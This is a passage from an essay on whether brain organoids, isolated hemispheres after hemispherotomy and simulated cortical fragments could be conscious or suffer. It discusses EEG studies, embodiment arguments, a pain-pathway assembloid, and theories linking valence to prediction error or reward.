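Reaching the "food" on Zhou and colleagues' grid added to a score, but the culture got its nutrients from the liquid around it, which a pump or a technician replaced regardless of how the agent did. Mircea Teodorescu, who works on the cart-pole project, says in UC Santa Cruz's *Effort aims to uncover the learning and reasoning potential of brain organoids* (2025) that a living brain keeps its internal balance naturally, whereas the team builds electronics and fluid channels to do this for organoids. Under the definition in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), an embodied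 system must have sensors, a means of acting, autonomy, and an identity that persists through time. A culture on a CL1 has the equivalent of sensors and muscles, but it probably isn't autonomous in any strong sense.

Individual cells do maintain themselves. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs lists self-repair among the advantages of computing with neurons, in an interview quoted in *AI Is Dead. Organoids Are Alive* (Rowlands, 2026). So the tissue has something to lose, its life, but nothing in these tasks puts that life at risk.

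*Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* describes an older experiment in which researchers connected the brainstem of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, to a mobile robot. When they changed the sensitivity of the sensors on one side, the brainstem tended to compensate, without any training signal or preset goal. Robbins and colleagues note that the circuits involved were vestibular, which means they serve balance. The aim seems to have come from the tissue's earlier role in keeping a fish upright. A simulated brain fragment copied from an animal could inherit aims in the same way.

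None of this settles whether a system can suffer. A patient on a ventilator depends on a machine but can still be in pain, and a plant maintains itself but probably feels nothing. The difference does matter for what could go wrong in these experiments, because an organoid doesn't need the virtual pole and isn't harmed by dropping it. If training harms the tissue at all, the likely cause is the stimulation itself, so welfare studies should examine the effects of the signals rather than the score. The cart-pole organoids received 0.3 seconds of stimulation after some of their failures. With the best settings on the CL1, each step took two or four seconds and the feedback lasted twice as long, so feedback pulses took up about two thirds of the playing time.

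### Is it intelligence?

Sergiu Pașca, a Stanford neuroscientist who builds assembloids, thinks the public claims go far beyond the results. "Attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous," he told The New York Times in November 2025. He was criticising start-ups that want to build computers around organoids, one of which says it is creating "a new computing life form". Cortical Labs advertises the CL1 with the phrase "Artificial Actual Intelligence". In the Times article, Tony Zador, a computational neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called trying to match silicon AI with organoids "fundamentally misguided", because neurons evolved for particular biological jobs and not as all-purpose computers.

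The field's answer depends partly on how it defines intelligence. Kagan told Scientific American that it is the ability to collate information and apply it in adaptive behaviour in a given environment. The CL1 cultures meet that definition, if only just. So does the small artificial network that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison, which had a single layer of eight hidden units. Pașca is right that this is not what most people mean by intelligence, but his objection doesn't affect the measurements. Zhou and colleagues also choose their words more carefully than the company does in its advertising. They avoid "memory" for their cultures because they have not yet defined it formally.

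The Santa Cruz group plans to spend $1.9 million from the US National Science Foundation on developing benchmarks for organoid intelligence and a version of the Turing test for organoids. It also wants to use this work to watch for signs of consciousness. Benchmarks would help determine how well organoids learn, but they are poorly suited to detecting consciousness, since even the eight-unit network eventually reached about three quarters of the maximum score on the grid.

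## Cortex cut off from the body after surgery

Surgery for epilepsy leaves some people with a large area of cortex that developed in a body but no longer receives sensory input or controls movement, whereas the organoids that balanced a virtual pole had feedback but had never been part of an animal. If experience requires a working loop through a body and its surroundings, the disconnected cortex should have no experience. Because it cannot report anything, the evidence comes from recordings of its activity and from people who temporarily lost most of their contact with the world and later described that period.

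### A hemisphere left inside the skull

Surgeons perform hemispherotomy, mostly on children, when drugs fail to control seizures that start in one damaged half of the brain. They cut the fibres connecting the damaged hemisphere to the other hemisphere, the thalamus, the brainstem and the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures involved in movement. Seizures can then no longer spread. The hemisphere stays in place and keeps its blood supply, because removing it causes more complications.

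The patients are clearly conscious afterwards. Their other hemisphere is still connected to the body, and they can talk, think and recover at least some movement. The better-known split-brain surgery cuts only the connections between the hemispheres, so both halves still receive signals from the senses and control muscles.

In some patients, signals from the nose still reach the disconnected cortex, so its isolation is incomplete. That cortex is in an open loop, because it may receive signals about smells but cannot make the patient sniff or turn away.

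### Why awareness might survive without input or output

In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) define an "island of awareness" as a conscious system whose experiences are not shaped by sensory input and cannot be expressed through movement. They suggest that one might exist in an isolated hemisphere, an organoid, or a whole brain kept alive outside the skull. In an experiment they describe, researchers restored circulation and some cell functions in pig brains up to four hours after death. The brains showed no EEG activity, but the solution that sustained them also suppressed neural firing.

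The argument starts with people who lose sensory input, motor output or both but remain conscious. A brainstem injury can leave someone with locked-in syndrome, able to move only their eyes, and a few patients can't move even those. During dreams, the brain blocks most sensory signals and inhibits the neurons that drive muscles. Ketamine can block signals from the body thoroughly enough for surgery, yet some patients have vivid and terrifying experiences under it.

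Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, comes closest to complete disconnection. Patients can lose all movement, including eye and facial reflexes, and many of their sensory nerves stop working. The condition can resemble brain death, but the EEG shows a normal waking pattern or only mild slowing, and some patients who recover remember being vividly conscious while completely paralysed.

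We know about these experiences only because the patients recovered. But whether someone recovers later cannot affect whether they are experiencing anything now, so a brain in the same state that never recovered would presumably have experiences too. These cases are strong evidence that experience does not depend, from moment to moment, on acting and sensing the result. They are weaker evidence about an isolated hemisphere, because all these people still had a whole brain, which probably still received at least a little information from the body.

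### EEG recordings from ten children

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, compared recordings from before and after surgery in ten children (*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, 2025). Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven and a large region towards the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three.

The first recording took place about six months before surgery on average, when the children were between two and 11 years old. The second took place 20 months after surgery on average, and almost three years after in one case. The children were awake, lying on a bed or in a parent's arms, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons. The team removed epileptic discharges and analysed at least three minutes of the remaining activity from each recording.

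After surgery, large slow waves appeared over the isolated cortex even though the child was awake. Activity at 0.5 to 2 hertz increased in all ten patients. The team also measured how quickly the strength of the signal falls as frequency rises, which approximately follows this formula:

$$P(f) \approx C f^{\beta}$$

*P*(*f*) is the power at frequency *f*, *C* is a constant, and *β* is a negative number called the spectral exponent. Power at 10 hertz is a hundredth of the power at 1 hertz if *β* is −2, and a thousandth if *β* is −3, so slow activity makes up more of the signal when the exponent is more negative. The exponent typically becomes more negative in deep sleep, under many anaesthetics and in the vegetative state. It is also less sensitive than raw power to how much cortex is left under the electrodes.

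The exponent fell in the isolated cortex of all ten patients. Colombo and colleagues compared the values with those of 44 children without neurological abnormalities, recorded awake and asleep. The isolated cortex had values between those of the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep, while the opposite hemisphere had roughly waking values. The isolated cortex differed from ordinary sleep in that its slow waves were smaller and longer, and it lacked sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus.

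These findings count against awareness for two reasons. Slow waves reflect moments when many cortical neurons stop firing, which interrupts the complex interactions that, according to some theories, consciousness requires. Also, sleepers whose EEG has a similar background of slow waves are more likely to say, when woken, that they were experiencing nothing.

But the findings do not rule out awareness. In three studies that repeatedly woke people from non-REM sleep, 12% to 45% of awakenings produced a dream report. A large survey found that even in the deepest stage, people reported no experience only about 70% of the time. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, can be conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes could also miss a small region with more wakeful activity. Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness is probably absent or reduced, which seems right.

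Evidence from brain scans is more ambiguous. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, studied two children. A computer program grouped the activity in the children's isolated cortex with that of minimally conscious patients. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy to look for the default-mode network, a group of regions whose activity rises and falls together and increases during daydreaming and remembering.

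Only eight of the isolated hemispheres were intact enough to analyse. In these, activity in the front and back of the network still rose and fell together much as in healthy people, but the usual opposition between the network and other regions was weaker. Bauer and colleagues call the network's activity necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. The claim that it is necessary is doubtful, since Colombo and colleagues note that the network can break down during vivid psychedelic experiences. The network can also persist in deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma, so the EEG evidence deserves more weight.

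Another test would send a magnetic pulse into the isolated cortex and measure the complexity of the response. Bayne and colleagues recommend this method because it has detected consciousness in dreamers and in people under ketamine, but they warn that stimulation could be risky in a brain prone to seizures. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen (2020), in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, object that researchers set the threshold for consciousness using people's reports or behaviour, and isolated cortex can provide neither. Reports from people who have woken from dreams or ketamine partly answer this objection, because they show that the threshold works in people who were disconnected from their surroundings. It is less clear whether the threshold applies to cortex without a thalamus, and even less clear for an organoid.

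### Lost feedback or lost arousal?

Hemispherotomy is an imperfect test of whether experience needs feedback, because it also cuts the pathways that keep the cortex awake. Input from the brainstem and thalamus normally makes cortical neurons easier to excite. Without that input, an isolated hemisphere could fall into a sleep-like state even if experience doesn't need feedback.

Two observations suggest that lost arousal explains the slow waves better than lost feedback does. The healthy hemisphere also lost its connections to the other half of the brain, but it kept its connections to the brainstem and thalamus, and its activity did not slow significantly. Patients with Guillain–Barré syndrome can lose nearly all movement and much of their sensation while their EEG remains close to normal.

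Animal experiments show that the size of the isolated area also affects its activity. A piece of cortex measuring 10 by 6 millimetres produced a burst only once every 10 to 33 seconds. One with ten times the area produced slow waves about once per second, as in dreamless sleep.

Bayne and colleagues suggest that electrical or chemical stimulation might replace the missing arousal and perhaps restore some form of consciousness. If the deeper structures only trigger the right state in the cortex, an artificial substitute could work, just as either lightning or a cigarette can start a forest fire. But if activity in these structures is part of the basis of experience, isolated cortex could never be conscious, although a whole brain outside the skull might be.

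A better experiment would preserve the arousal pathways and cut only the connections to the senses and muscles. Bayne and colleagues instead propose isolating a hemisphere in animals, keeping its visual input in some and removing it in others. That would test the effect of open-loop input, but not of feedback.

Developers can easily separate arousal from feedback in a simulated fragment. They could add a steady excitatory current to every model neuron without giving the fragment senses, muscles or a task. If wakeful activity matters more than feedback, adding this current could matter more for the fragment's welfare than connecting it to a game.

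### What a brain in a vat would need

Enactivists, who think experience is something a whole organism does, can accept that dreamers and paralysed people are conscious, because they still have living bodies that their brains help to regulate. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) develop this point in *Embodiment or Envatment?* by working out what it would take to keep a brain conscious in a vat.

The vat would have to increase blood flow to each small area of the brain as neurons there became more active. It would also need to adjust the supply of glucose, which a brain normally controls partly by triggering the release of adrenaline and cortisol, and cortisol in turn affects the brain. To reproduce normal vision, the equipment would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve and update the signals whenever the brain tried to move its eyes. The brain and the vat would control each other to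 the same degree, so Cosmelli and Thompson say the vat would be a surrogate body.

Cosmelli and Thompson use this to challenge a common argument that the body merely causes experience and is not part of it. The argument relies on imagining the body removed while everything in the brain stays the same. They reply that this may be impossible, because neural activity changes the body's chemistry, which in turn changes neural activity. They argue that if the processes behind consciousness cannot occur without a body, we have reason to count the body as part of what realises consciousness.

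Their account of what a vat would need is convincing, but this last step is not. Two systems can depend on each other without both being part of what one of them does. A computer's processor would overheat without its fan, and the fan speeds up when the processor works harder, but the fan does none of the calculating. The step is even weaker for software, since a replay run can keep a simulated brain's activity the same without a live body.

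An isolated hemisphere retains part of what Cosmelli and Thompson require. Bauer and colleagues detected the network with a scanner that measures blood oxygen, so the hemisphere's blood flow must still respond to neural activity, at least to some extent. But the hemisphere has lost the nerve connections through which a brain monitors and regulates the rest of the body. An enactivist could therefore say that their theory predicts its sleep-like state. The loss of arousal would also explain this state, so the EEG results do not favour either explanation.

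*Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (Thompson and Cosmelli, 2011) compares a disembodied brain to a disembodied stomach. Even if the stomach went through all its usual internal states, it would not be digesting anything. The comparison illustrates the enactive view well but is a poor argument for it, because digestion requires food by definition, whereas it is still disputed whether experience requires anything outside the brain.

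Zilio (2022), in *A Ghost in the Shell or an Anatomically Constrained Phenomenon?*, defends a weaker connection between experience and the body. Experience always has a centre, a point of view from which things appear near or far, past or future. Zilio calls this the "spatiotemporal body", and it does not require an anatomical body. A dream can have such a centre, and perhaps an isolated hemisphere or a simulation could too, so this version of embodiment does not require live feedback. Some experiences may not have much of a centre. In *Nothingness Is All There Is*, some sleepers describe awareness without any distinct object, although some of them still had a sense of being there.

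### Two constraints that would exclude organoids

Bayne has since become more sceptical about organoids. In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, Croxford and Bayne (2024) argue that organoids without sensory input or motor output are not plausible candidates for consciousness, because they do not meet two requirements that most theories should accept.

The first is that only a brain with a history of having a body and interacting with the world has a real chance of being conscious. Dreamers meet this requirement because it concerns their past, not what they sense now. Croxford and Bayne point out that every system we know to be conscious has such a history, and that a fetus's body shapes its brain from early on. They compare consciousness to reading. A creature that had never seen text might conceivably be able to read, but nobody has found one.

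They also cite people born with cataracts in both eyes, who have permanent difficulty seeing fine detail and shapes if surgeons remove the cataracts after the age of ten. People who develop cataracts as adults see normally as soon as surgeons remove them, even decades later. This shows that some lasting visual abilities depend on early input, but not that experience itself does. The people born with cataracts were conscious all along, and after surgery they could see, though poorly.

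The comparison with reading assumes that a brain acquires consciousness through practice. Some organisation develops without practice, including the firing sequences that van der Molen's team found in organoids. Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, also call the usual arguments from embodiment "too simplistic", although they see no current evidence of consciousness in organoids linked to AI. The first requirement is therefore a sensible starting assumption, but the evidence for it comes only from animals, which always grow up with bodies.

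It is also unclear how much history a brain would need. Cosmelli and Thompson describe how feedback from small muscle twitches during sleep, similar to the movements of a human fetus, helps organise spinal reflexes and the cortex's map of the body. If such feedback is enough, an organoid might acquire some of the necessary history from a robot or virtual body.

Croxford and Bayne's argument does not cover organoids connected to robots or computers, and they say there may be a strong case for precautions with such systems. On their view, then, welfare concern could become reasonable once an organoid has a body. They do not say whether a loop as simple as pole-balancing would be enough.

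The second requirement for consciousness is having representations, which are states that stand for something. Global workspace and higher-order theories both assume this. Croxford and Bayne argue that a pattern represents something only if a system uses it as a representation, or is ready to. Seaweed that happens to spell "dragon" on a beach is not a word unless someone treats it as one. Similarly, an organoid could contain something shaped like the brain's map of the body that does not represent a body. Croxford and Bayne think organoids are very unlikely to learn to use representations without input from a body or the world.

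This argument depends on what counts as use. Neurons in an organoid respond to one another, but so do parts of many systems that represent nothing. In DishBrain, software outside the culture treated the neurons' firing as a command to move a paddle, so it is hard to say whether the firing was a representation for the neurons. Self-driving cars meet the requirement much more clearly than organoids do, as Croxford and Bayne acknowledge, so meeting it is only weak evidence of consciousness.

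Integrated information theory does not require representations for consciousness, and one of its leading supporters thinks some organoids could be conscious. Croxford and Bayne reply that the theory also allows for conscious thermostats, so anyone who takes precautions for organoids on this basis should take them for thermostats too. But the theory's measure, Φ, comes in degrees, so supporters could limit precautions to systems with high values.

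### A past with a body and feedback in the present

The cases above differ in whether a system once had a body, whether it has feedback now, and whether anything keeps it awake.

| System | Past life with a body | Feedback from a body or world now | Arousal from brainstem and thalamus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Yes | Very little | Yes |
| Person with severe Guillain–Barré syndrome | Yes | Very little | Yes |
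| Isolated hemisphere | Yes | None | None |
| Unconnected cortical organoid | None | None | None |
| Organoid balancing a pole | None | Through a simulated cart | None |
| Simulated copy of adult cortex | Only through copied wiring | Only if developers add it | Only if developers imitate it |

Dreamers and paralysed people have past experience of having a body, which an organoid lacks. An organoid can therefore be a poor candidate for consciousness even if consciousness does not require live feedback from a body. Colombo and colleagues make the same point when they say that some arguments against conscious organoids do not apply to an isolated hemisphere.

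A simulated fragment copied from an adult brain is harder to classify. An accurate copy would have the wiring that the brain developed in a body. If a past with a body matters because it builds that wiring, the copy would resemble the isolated hemisphere more than the organoid, and never having had a body itself would not be a good reason to dismiss it.

But if the past itself matters, the copy doesn't have one. Croxford and Bayne lean towards this view when they suggest that perhaps only tissue that developed in an embodied brain can be a genuine visual cortex. As a claim about consciousness, this has the odd implication that two physically identical pieces of tissue, with the same firing and connections, could differ in whether they had experiences because of where they grew. Their main argument is about how bodies shape neural organisation, and it supports the first view better.

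The eight people whose isolated hemispheres Bauer and colleagues analysed had surgery at ages ranging from less than a year to 49. A larger study could compare hemispheres disconnected in infancy with those disconnected in adulthood, to help show how much a history of living with a body matters. If both had similar activity, a long history would seem less important, at least for that kind of activity.

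### Brain tissue that surgeons remove

Researchers have long studied brain tissue that surgeons remove from patients. Harris and colleagues note that this tissue can be much larger than an organoid, has a mature structure and may have formed memories. Yet people generally treat it as having no consciousness or moral status. Harris and colleagues conclude that worrying about consciousness in current organoids is premature.

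How people treat removed tissue is not evidence about whether it has experiences, since they may never have considered the question carefully. The argument works better as a test of consistency, because someone who worries about a small, immature organoid but not about a larger piece of adult cortex has to explain the difference. They could decide to worry about both, but small isolated pieces of cortex in animals show almost no neural activity, which is a better reason than custom for not worrying much about either.

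Few people think that removed brain tissue can have experiences just because it was once part of a body. Croxford and Bayne use the example of a brain area that is active when people see faces. They write that if someone cut out part of this area and stimulated it in a dish, we would have no evidence that it produced any experience. In an intact brain, the area works with many others, but the piece in the dish is no longer connected to them.

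A simulated cubic millimetre of visual cortex is more like this piece than like an isolated hemisphere. Its wiring reflects an animal's past, but it lacks nearly all the regions that once used its signals, and connecting it to a game would not replace them. A faithful copy of an entire adult cortex would be much more like the isolated hemisphere. If developers also gave it enough excitation to produce waking activity, the argument from slow waves, which counts against awareness in the children's isolated cortex, would no longer apply.

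## The pain-pathway assembloid and whether a feedback signal can hurt

Recordings from isolated cortex bear on whether tissue could be conscious, but a conscious system might feel nothing good or bad. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, a paper on the legal issues, assumes that an organoid could have bare sensations sooner than it could have pain or pleasure. Welfare concern is mostly about pain and pleasure, so it matters what a neural system would need in order to have them.

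In April 2025, Ji-il Kim, Kent Imaizumi and colleagues in Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford reproduced much of the pathway that carries pain signals to the human cortex. They joined four organoids into one assembloid and used a chemical from chili peppers to set off activity that spread from one end to the other. Pașca says the tissue feels no pain.

### Four organoids in a row

Pain signals from the skin reach the cortex in stages. Sensory neurons, whose cell bodies lie in clusters beside the spine, carry the signal into the back of the spinal cord. Neurons there pass it to the thalamus, and thalamic neurons pass it to the somatosensory cortex, which maps sensations onto the body. The team grew one organoid for each of the four stages.

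Each organoid was just under 2.5 millimetres wide and contained close to a million cells, as Goldman (2025) reports in *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain treatment*. The researchers only lined them up side by side, in the order of the pathway. After about 100 days the organoids had fused into a strand almost a centimetre long, and the neurons of each had formed working connections with those of the next.

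Waves of activity then began to travel along the strand without any stimulus, starting in the sensory organoid and reaching the spinal, thalamic and cortical ones in turn. When the team treated the sensory organoid with capsaicin, the compound that makes chili peppers burn, waves followed immediately. According to *Decoding Pain*, a review of laboratory models, the team also used a compound related to ATP, a molecule that injured cells release.

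The researchers next edited the gene for Nav1.7, a channel that helps neurons fire by letting in sodium ions. Nav1.7 is abundant in the sensory neurons outside the brain and spinal cord and scarce elsewhere. One mutation causes "man-on-fire syndrome", in which mild warmth produces searing pain, according to NHPR's *Pain pathway in a dish could aid search for new analgesic drugs* (2025). Assembloids with this mutation produced spontaneous waves more often than those without it.

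Other mutations disable the channel and leave people unable to feel pain. With the channel disabled, the sensory organoid's neurons still fired in response to a pain-inducing chemical, but the coordinated wave through the other organoids disappeared. The team had expected the sensory organoid itself to become less active.

The same mutation removes both pain and the coordinated wave, but this doesn't show that pain consists in the wave. Both would also disappear if the wave only carried information that later stages need, just as cutting a telephone cable ends the conversation between the people at either end.

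### Detecting damage and feeling pain

Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli and the transmission of signals about them. Pain is an experience, and nociception can occur without it, as probably happened in the severed spinal cords that learned from shocks. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition caused by certain brain injuries, recognise a pinprick as painful and can say where it is, but do not mind it.

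Pașca told Goldman that "the assembloids themselves don't 'feel' any pain," because other brain regions would have to process the signals before they became unpleasant. He thinks the assembloid can detect a painful stimulus but has no emotional response to it. Guo-li Ming, an organoid researcher outside the team, pointed out to NHPR that humans have two major pathways carrying pain signals to the brain and the model has only one.

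Kirsty Bannister, a pain neuroscientist at Imperial College London, also thinks the assembloid cannot model the experience of pain. It lacks the descending pathway, through which the brain strengthens or weakens signals in the spinal cord. Sitaraman goes further in *Neural Assembloids Recreate a Key Pain-Sensing Circuit in a Dish* and writes that this pathway creates the feeling of pain. That seems too strong, because the pathway could change how much something hurts without creating the pain.

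Pașca is very probably right about this assembloid, which corresponds to an early stage of fetal development. But his reason is that parts are missing, and researchers keep adding parts. The Stanford assembloid already has the pain-sensing neurons whose absence reassured Christof Koch in 2019, and some of the circuitry, including thalamic tissue connected to cortex. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) recommends precautions in proportion to concerns about consciousness. It lists the lack of a peripheral nervous system among the limits of organoids, but a sensory organoid supplies a small part of one.

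In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, Henry Greely imagines an assembloid of 20 carefully selected organoids. He says it could be about the size of a mouse brain, and that we are quite sure mice feel pain. With organoids like Stanford's, it would have about 20 million cells, less than a third of the number of neurons in a mouse's brain. The choice of organoids would matter more than the assembloid's size, because twenty pieces of visual cortex would be less worrying than five organoids that included the regions behind pain's unpleasantness.

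### Pain without an incoming signal

In Live Science's *Tiny 'brains' grown in the lab could become conscious and feel pain*, J. Lomax Boyd, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that an organoid with the right internal architecture for representing pain would not need an outside signal to feel it. He gives phantom limb pain as an example.

If Boyd is right, the brain's lack of pain receptors does not support the common reassurance that organoids might not be vulnerable to pain. Surgeons can cut into the brain of a patient who is awake because it lacks these receptors, but that brain can still produce pain. Koplin and Savulescu (2019) offer the reassurance in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, but they add that an organoid might grow meninges, the membranes around the brain, which do have receptors, and that it could suffer in other ways, such as from sensory deprivation.

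Phantom pain is an imperfect example, because the cut nerves in a stump can keep firing and may supply the signal. A better example is the pain some people develop in an uninjured arm or leg after a stroke damages the thalamus.

Christopher Wood, who led the paper arguing that organoids could be conscious, told Live Science that phantom pain might depend on remembering the limb. A simulated fragment copied from an adult brain might have such a memory if the copied wiring preserved it, so Wood's reply is less reassuring about simulations than about organoids.

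Boyd's argument shows that cutting off a system's input is not a reliable way to protect it. Because the argument is conditional, it does not show that any existing tissue is in pain.

In *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture*, Boyd (2024) uses a classification of nervous systems by how information flows through them. Diffuse networks, like a jellyfish's, and mostly one-way systems, like a roundworm's, can support responses to harm. Boyd hypothesizes that suffering or frustration may require recurrent circuits, in which later stages send signals back to earlier ones. Insects have such circuits, which could let an animal compare what happens with what it expected and register when the outcome is worse than expected.

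Boyd says that no data yet confirm this link, and that studies of organoids had not reported this pattern of information flow. The proposal has an advantage over a checklist of brain regions, because valence processing is spread widely across the adult brain and an organoid may be organised differently. But comparing outcomes with expectations cannot be enough for suffering, since a few lines of software can do it. The program that trained the pole-balancing organoids met this part of Boyd's criterion by subtracting the expected score from the actual one after every attempt. Nobody has shown that the organoids made any such comparison.

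### Random pulses and doses of dopamine

A training signal can be called negative because a system does less of whatever precedes it, or because it feels bad. The DishBrain experiment showed at most that its random pulses after a miss were negative in the first sense. The pulses reached cortical cells through the same electrodes as the signals about the ball, and those cells had no known circuit for making any signal feel unpleasant.

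The effect of a current depends on where it goes, so the pulses alone do not show whether the feedback hurts. When researchers stimulate a person's visual cortex, the person usually reports flashes of light, but a similar current in a pain pathway could hurt. An unpredictable signal also need not be unpleasant, since people can enjoy unfamiliar music.

Some organoid platforms offer dopamine as a reward. FinalSpark, a Swiss company that rents out remote access to organoids, can release dopamine by shining ultraviolet light on molecules that hold it in an inactive form. In animals, many dopamine neurons fire more when an outcome is better than expected, and the dopamine helps strengthen the connections that led to the outcome. An organoid with suitable receptors might therefore learn from dopamine.

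The organoid would not necessarily enjoy the dopamine. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found in the 1990s that rats with almost no dopamine stopped seeking food but still made the facial movements that normally accompany a pleasant taste. Dopamine seems to matter more for wanting and learning than for pleasure. In adult brains, researchers have linked pleasure to small "hedonic hotspots", several of them in deep structures that a cortical organoid lacks. "Reward" therefore describes how experimenters use the dopamine, which may or may not feel good.

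### Valence as a change in prediction error

Some theorists would give random pulses more significance. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, start from the theory behind DishBrain, in which free energy *F* measures roughly how badly a system predicts its input. They define valence as the rate at which free energy falls:

$$v(t) = -\frac{dF}{dt}$$

Valence is positive while predictions are improving and negative while they are getting worse. If free energy stays the same, valence is neutral, however surprising the input. Joffily and Coricelli also use the way the rate itself changes to distinguish several emotions:

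| | Change is speeding up | Change is slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy is falling | Hope | Happiness |
| Free energy is rising | Fear | Unhappiness |

Relief occurs when free energy stops rising and begins to fall, and disappointment when it does the opposite.

They tested the idea on a simulated agent that had to estimate how often a slot machine paid out. The chance of a payout was 50% for the first 100 plays, then switched between 90% and 10% every 20 plays before returning to 50%. With its valence signal turned off, the agent settled on 50% and missed the changes. With the signal on, rising free energy made the agent less certain of its estimate, so it learned faster and followed the changes. It performed much like a more complicated agent that estimated how changeable the odds were.

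So a signal of this kind is useful for learning. It is much less clear that it is valence in the sense that matters for welfare, as DishBrain's random pulses illustrate. Suppose a culture's free energy is 1 bit per pulse during play and 3 bits per pulse during the noise, and takes half a second to change between the two.

| Period | Length | Free energy | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise begins | 0.5 seconds | Rises from 1 to 3 | −4 per second |
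| Noise continues | 3.5 seconds | Stays at 3 | 0 |
| Noise ends | 0.5 seconds | Falls from 3 to 1 | +4 per second |

On this definition, the noise is bad only as it begins, and its end is exactly as good as its beginning was bad. The total is zero, and the numbers chosen make no difference to that. Adding up valence over any period gives:

$$\int_0^T v(t)\,dt = F(0) - F(T)$$

The sum of valence over time depends only on the free energy at the start and the end. If free energy returns to its original level, the good and bad moments cancel out, whatever happened in between. Joffily and Coricelli do not claim that welfare is this sum, but anyone who used their definition to judge an experiment would need a way to avoid this result.

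Steady pain is the clearest difficulty. A person with constant back pain may predict it perfectly and still hurt. Joffily and Coricelli's model includes a separate "mood" that can stay negative for a long time, but in their simulations mood is a fixed number they chose, not one determined by changes in free energy.

They discuss surprises that feel good and expected events that feel bad. An old friend's unexpected visit, they say, violates expectations about where the friend is but fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to loved ones. A pedestrian may expect an approaching bicycle to hit them, but the collision still violates their more general expectation of walking down the street safely. So one event can have positive valence at one level of the brain's model and negative valence at another.

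This is plausible for people, but it makes the theory hard to test, because its defenders can always move a counterexample to another level. Joffily and Coricelli reply that researchers should specify the model first and then test its predictions. That would work for a human volunteer who can report feelings. But nobody knows what model a neuron culture has, if it has one, so we cannot yet use the theory to determine whether a miss is unpleasant for it. Appealing to different levels also doesn't explain steady pain, because a constant violation at every level still gives a valence of zero.

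The definition is also very broad. Joffily and Coricelli say an agent can have valence without representing it, and their slot-machine agent has both positive and negative valence. Hardly anyone would think that agent suffers. A defender could say that valence becomes a feeling only in a conscious system, but would then need a separate account of which systems are conscious.

*Deeply Felt Affect* (Hesp, Smith and colleagues, 2021) ties valence to an agent's confidence in its model of action. Confidence rises when actions turn out better than the agent expected, which gives positive valence, and falls when they turn out worse. *What is mood?* describes a similar view, in which negative emotion involves a sense of helplessness and a loss of confidence about what one's actions will bring.

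This account gives feedback a larger role, because an agent learns how well its actions work by seeing their results. But valence depends on the agent's estimate of its control, which can be wrong. A replay would involve the same estimates as the original run, so on this view it would have the same valence.

A prisoner who knows exactly what each possible action will bring can still be miserable, so confidence alone cannot make a state good. Defenders can answer that the theory includes an animal's needs in its expectations. The animal "expects" to be fed and uninjured, so an action model that reliably leads to hunger is a bad one. This is a good answer for animals, because evolution gave them such needs, but it leaves open what, if anything, a culture or a simulated patch of cortex expects in this sense. If a developer supplies the expectations, it is also hard to tell which outcomes are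 bad for the system.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a simulated fragment plays an endless game of Pong, and a program gives it a numerical reward after each ball. In reinforcement learning, the value *V* of a situation is the expected total of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

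Now add a constant *c* to every reward. The extra amount is *c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* and so on, which adds up to *c*/(1 − γ). Every value therefore changes by the same amount:

$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = V(s) + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

Since this is true whatever the fragment does, the best way to play remains the best.

For example, let γ be 0.9, and let the fragment return 80% of balls if it follows them and 40% if it keeps the paddle still. With a reward of +1 for a hit and −1 for a miss, following the ball earns 0.6 per ball on average, which gives a value of 6. Keeping still loses 0.2 per ball, for a value of −2. Adding or subtracting 2 from every reward changes both values by 20:

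| Reward for a hit | Reward for a miss | Value of following | Value of keeping still | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 6 | −2 | 8 |
| +3 | +1 | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| −1 | −3 | −14 | −22 | 8 |

Three fragments trained with these rewards could end up playing identically, even though every outcome in the second row has a positive reward and even a hit in the third row has a negative one. Someone watching the paddle could tell that the fragment favours hits over misses, but not whether hits are good for it or misses are bad for it. A negative reward in the code is therefore no evidence of suffering, and changing it to a positive one would not make a fragment's life better.

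Prediction-error theorists can partly avoid this problem. The reward prediction error compares a reward, plus the discounted value of the next situation, with the value of the current one:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Once the fragment has learned the new values, subtracting 2 from every reward changes the three terms by −2, −18 and +20, so the error stays the same. If the developer also lowers the fragment's starting values by 20, the errors match from the first ball. A theorist who identifies valence with this error can therefore say that all three fragments feel the same. But the theorist then faces the earlier difficulty with steady pain, because a fragment that always gets the −3 it expects has an error of zero.

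The result depends on the game never ending. A program that earns +1 for each second it balances a pole does best to keep the pole up, but if we subtract 2, so that it earns −1 per second, it does best to drop the pole immediately. A system's attempts to end its task may therefore be evidence that continuing is worse than stopping. This only compares two outcomes by the system's own score, though. The developer chose what stopping is worth, usually zero, and could restore the original behaviour by lowering that value too.

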